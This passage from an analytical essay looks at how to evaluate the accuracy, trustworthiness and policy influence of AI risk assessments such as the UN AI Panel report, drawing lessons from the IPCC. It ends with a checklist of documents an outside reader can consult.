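To show that consensus caused the caution, researchers would need each author's private estimate from before the discussion, the group's published estimate and the eventual outcome. They would need the private estimates to tell whether the group changed anyone's mind or simply contained cautious people, and the outcome to tell whether any change made the estimate less accurate.

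One of the paper's examples suggests that scientists can be cautious without a consensus procedure. In the 1980s and 1990s, many geologists resisted the idea that a meteorite had killed the dinosaurs, partly because it seemed too dramatic. They did not have to agree on a report, and no industry was pressing them to reject the idea. Group drafting might add to this caution, but the climate record does not show that it does. Galiani and colleagues also found that IPCC summaries lean towards the severe end of the underlying ranges, which makes it less likely that consensus simply leads to caution.

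Maria Ressa described a similar mechanism when she presented the UN AI Panel's report. According to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Hybrid briefing by the UN Secretary-General to introduce the preliminary report*, she said that a group of 40 scientists does not "drift toward the most alarming claim" but builds "toward the center", and that the most contested findings need the most evidence. She meant this as reassurance, but if members ask for extra evidence only when a claim is alarming, they will produce the bias that Brysse's team described. They can avoid it by asking for as much evidence for contested claims that are comforting.

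### Testing the accuracy of AI assessments

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 22 experts, who saw the appeal of an IPCC-like body to bring together independent risk models. But they warned that the IPCC's consensus structure had exposed it to political pressure and that its reports had understated the pace of climate change. They thought an AI body would face similar pressure, because developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to downplay their systems' risks.

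The workshop did not test this expectation, though it is plausible, and the temperature record does not fit the claim about the IPCC very well. The incentives around AI also conflict. A developer may play down a danger to avoid regulation but exaggerate a capability to impress investors, while a safety organisation may find it easier to raise money when people are worried.

The workshop identified another, non-political reason why estimates of AI risk might be too low. A risk model covers only the scenarios its builders choose. If they model three ways that criminals could misuse AI and there are ten, the total will probably be too low even if all three estimates are perfect. An assessment that uses such models should list the scenarios they leave out and describe the result as a lower bound where appropriate.

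Checking the estimates is difficult because the catastrophes they concern have not happened. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but AI assessors have no such records. Jackson and colleagues propose checking parts of a model instead. For example, researchers could give novice hackers access to an AI system, measure how much better they perform, and compare the result with the model's estimate before adding the new data to the model. This would test one step between an AI capability and real harm, but not whether criminals would attempt the attack or how well defenders would respond. The workshop participants also wanted modellers to list their assumptions and revisit the list when a much more capable system or a new kind of attack appears.

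Other claims in AI assessments can be checked within a year. Ressa said the figures in the UN AI Panel's report ran through May 2026. The report cites a trend in the length of software tasks that AI can complete. If the trend continues, those tasks should be 3.3 to 8 times as long by May 2027, when the first full annual report is due. The Panel could compare that range with the actual result on the first page of the new report. The AI Safety Report's three scenarios for 2030 would be much harder to check, because almost any outcome would fit one of them.

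Scoring forecasts could also reveal a bias in one direction. Suppose an AI report contains 30 forecasts, each with a range that the authors think is 80% likely to include the result. About 24 should be right. If 21 are right, the score is close to what the authors expected, but suppose that in eight of the nine misses AI advanced further than the range allowed. If mistakes in either direction were equally likely, at least eight of nine would fall on the same side only about 4% of the time. The authors would have good reason to suspect that they were underestimating progress.

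That calculation assumes the forecasts are independent, but they may not be. One breakthrough could push performance above the expected range on eight related tests at once, which would amount to a single forecasting mistake. A fair reviewer would group related forecasts before counting mistakes, and would choose which forecasts to score before seeing the results.

### What would show that people trust an assessment

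Trust needs to be tested separately from accuracy because people can believe a poor report or dismiss a good one. Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, thought that trust depended mostly on participation. Hughes recounts that when developing countries objected to accepting the first assessment, Bolin said many countries distrusted any assessment that their own experts and officials had played no part in. Bolin knew the delegates well, and his explanation fits the later history of the UN AI Panel, in which developing countries asked for a larger role. But he was reporting what governments told him, and they may have had other reasons to object, such as the likely cost of climate policy.

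By contrast, UN AI Panel co-chair Ressa told reporters at the launch that the report could be used in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it did not prescribe policy. Her co-chair, Bengio, said that recommendations would politicise the work. Avoiding them may help with undecided governments, but it did not win over the United States, which had voted against the Panel's membership before there was a report.

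The 1992 ozone warning suggests that careful wording offers limited protection against criticism. NASA had said only that a hole could develop, and the science behind the warning was sound, but when no hole appeared, newspapers still treated the warning as a failure. The *Wall Street Journal* called it a blow to the agency's credibility. These articles show how some journalists reacted, but they don't measure whether public trust fell.

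A survey taken after a scandal has a similar weakness unless someone asked the same questions beforehand. The IPCC admitted the Himalayan glacier error in January 2010, two months after the theft of emails from climate scientists at the University of East Anglia became public. Even a before-and-after survey could not easily separate the effects of these two events from each other, or from anything else that changed people's views that winter.

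An experiment would give a clearer answer. Researchers could show all participants the same finding about AI safety tests but randomly vary the description of the panel that produced it. They might tell one group that governments had approved the text, another that two authors worked for AI companies, and a third that the experts disagreed. Any sizeable difference in trust between the groups would probably come from the description.

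If about half of readers trust the basic version, such an experiment needs roughly 1,600 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference. Recruiting that many members of the public is feasible, but recruiting that many government officials is much harder. A study with 100 officials per version could reliably detect only differences of about 20 points or more. A small survey that finds no effect among officials would therefore be weak evidence about whether having company employees on a panel reduces their trust.

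The researchers should also include a version with an obvious flaw, such as a conclusion that the evidence does not support. An assessment body should want readers to trust the sound version more than the flawed one. If a change in procedure raises trust in both equally, it improves the body's image but does not help readers judge its work.

### From citation to influence

The IPCC's first assessment gave governments a shared starting point for the talks that led to the UN climate convention in 1992. But according to Hughes, its reports had no formal role in checking what governments did until the Paris Agreement created the global stocktake, which uses them as the "best available science". Negotiators now have to consider the reports every five years, although they can still choose to do little in response.

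Negotiations also influence the science. Negotiators adopted the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C, and the IPCC then assessed it. Someone who counted later references to the IPCC's 1.5°C report could easily credit scientists with a goal that came largely from politics. Identifying carbon dioxide and methane as gases that need collective targets is a better example of scientific influence, because the targets depend on knowing which gases cause warming.

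Countries differ in how they use IPCC reports. Many developed countries carry out their own climate assessments, while many developing countries rely on the IPCC to set priorities and prepare for negotiations, though few of them participate actively in its decisions. Some national focal points organise seminars across government when a report comes out, but others have nobody to help them. A focal point in a small meteorological office may also have little power to make an energy ministry read the findings. The governments that most need a report may therefore be the least able to use it. Paying for briefings in those countries might increase the report's use more than another round of editing would.

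The UN AI Panel's report has had less time to influence anyone. The Secretary-General sent it to every government on Wednesday 1 July 2026, and the Global Dialogue in Geneva opened the following Monday. Ministries had three working days to read it, including the day it came out. A minister whose speech in Geneva matched the report probably held that view already.

The co-chairs also wanted different things from the meeting. In interviews published in Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026), Bengio said he wanted more governments to understand the scenarios for AI's development, while Ressa asked whether member states would act. Researchers could measure gains in understanding by asking delegates the same factual questions before and after a briefing. To answer Ressa's question, they would need evidence that governments acted. The Panel's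 formal role at the Dialogue and Bengio's appearance before the Security Council in September show that the UN gave the Panel an audience, but not that any government changed a policy.

The UN AI Panel has made the clearest documented use of the AI Safety Report, but Bengio helps lead both the panel and the report, so this is weak evidence that the report has influenced people outside the two teams. Summaries by organisations such as IISD bring the report more readers but don't show what those readers did with it.

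Similar wording in a law and an assessment can also be misleading, because the assessment may not have influenced the law. The 2026 AI Safety Report (Bengio et al.) noted that a few jurisdictions were already turning risk-management practices into legal requirements. The report might encourage other countries to follow, or it might only describe a change that was happening anyway.

Some policy decisions would test an assessment's influence better than citations in speeches do. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI tells companies to model serious risks with "state of the art" methods but does not define them, as Jackson and colleagues point out. If EU officials wrote a definition and explained in a memo that they had chosen it because of the AI Safety Report, that would be good evidence of influence. The evidence would be stronger if an earlier draft had contained a different definition.

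### A checklist for a new AI report

An outsider can look for most of the documents below in an afternoon. If a document is missing, the finding it supports may still be correct, but readers have to take the authors' word for it. Someone with only an hour should start with the evidence behind the three findings most likely to affect a decision.

| Question | Document to look for | What to check in it |
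|---|---|---|
| Who chose the topics? | Mandate and outline | Reasons for leaving subjects out |
| Who chose the authors? | Selection criteria and a breakdown of the candidates | Whether gaps in the team also existed among the candidates |
| Who could gain from the findings? | Register of members' interests and donors | Amounts, dates and recusals |
| How strong is the evidence? | Method note and source list | Whether the original sources support the main findings |
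| Did the experts disagree? | Minority statements or individual estimates | How many held each view, and why |
| Who tried to change the text? | Review comments and replies | Answers to objections about the main findings |
| Does the summary match the report? | The full chapters | Lost qualifications, changed numbers and missing comparisons |
| Is it still current? | Evidence cut-off date and list of revisions | Major events since the cut-off |
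| Were earlier editions accurate? | Scored list of past forecasts | Whether most mistakes run in one direction |
| Do its intended readers trust it? | Survey questions, sample and results | Whether officials took part, and how many |
| Has anyone used it? | Government memos and successive drafts of a policy | A change that officials attribute to the report |
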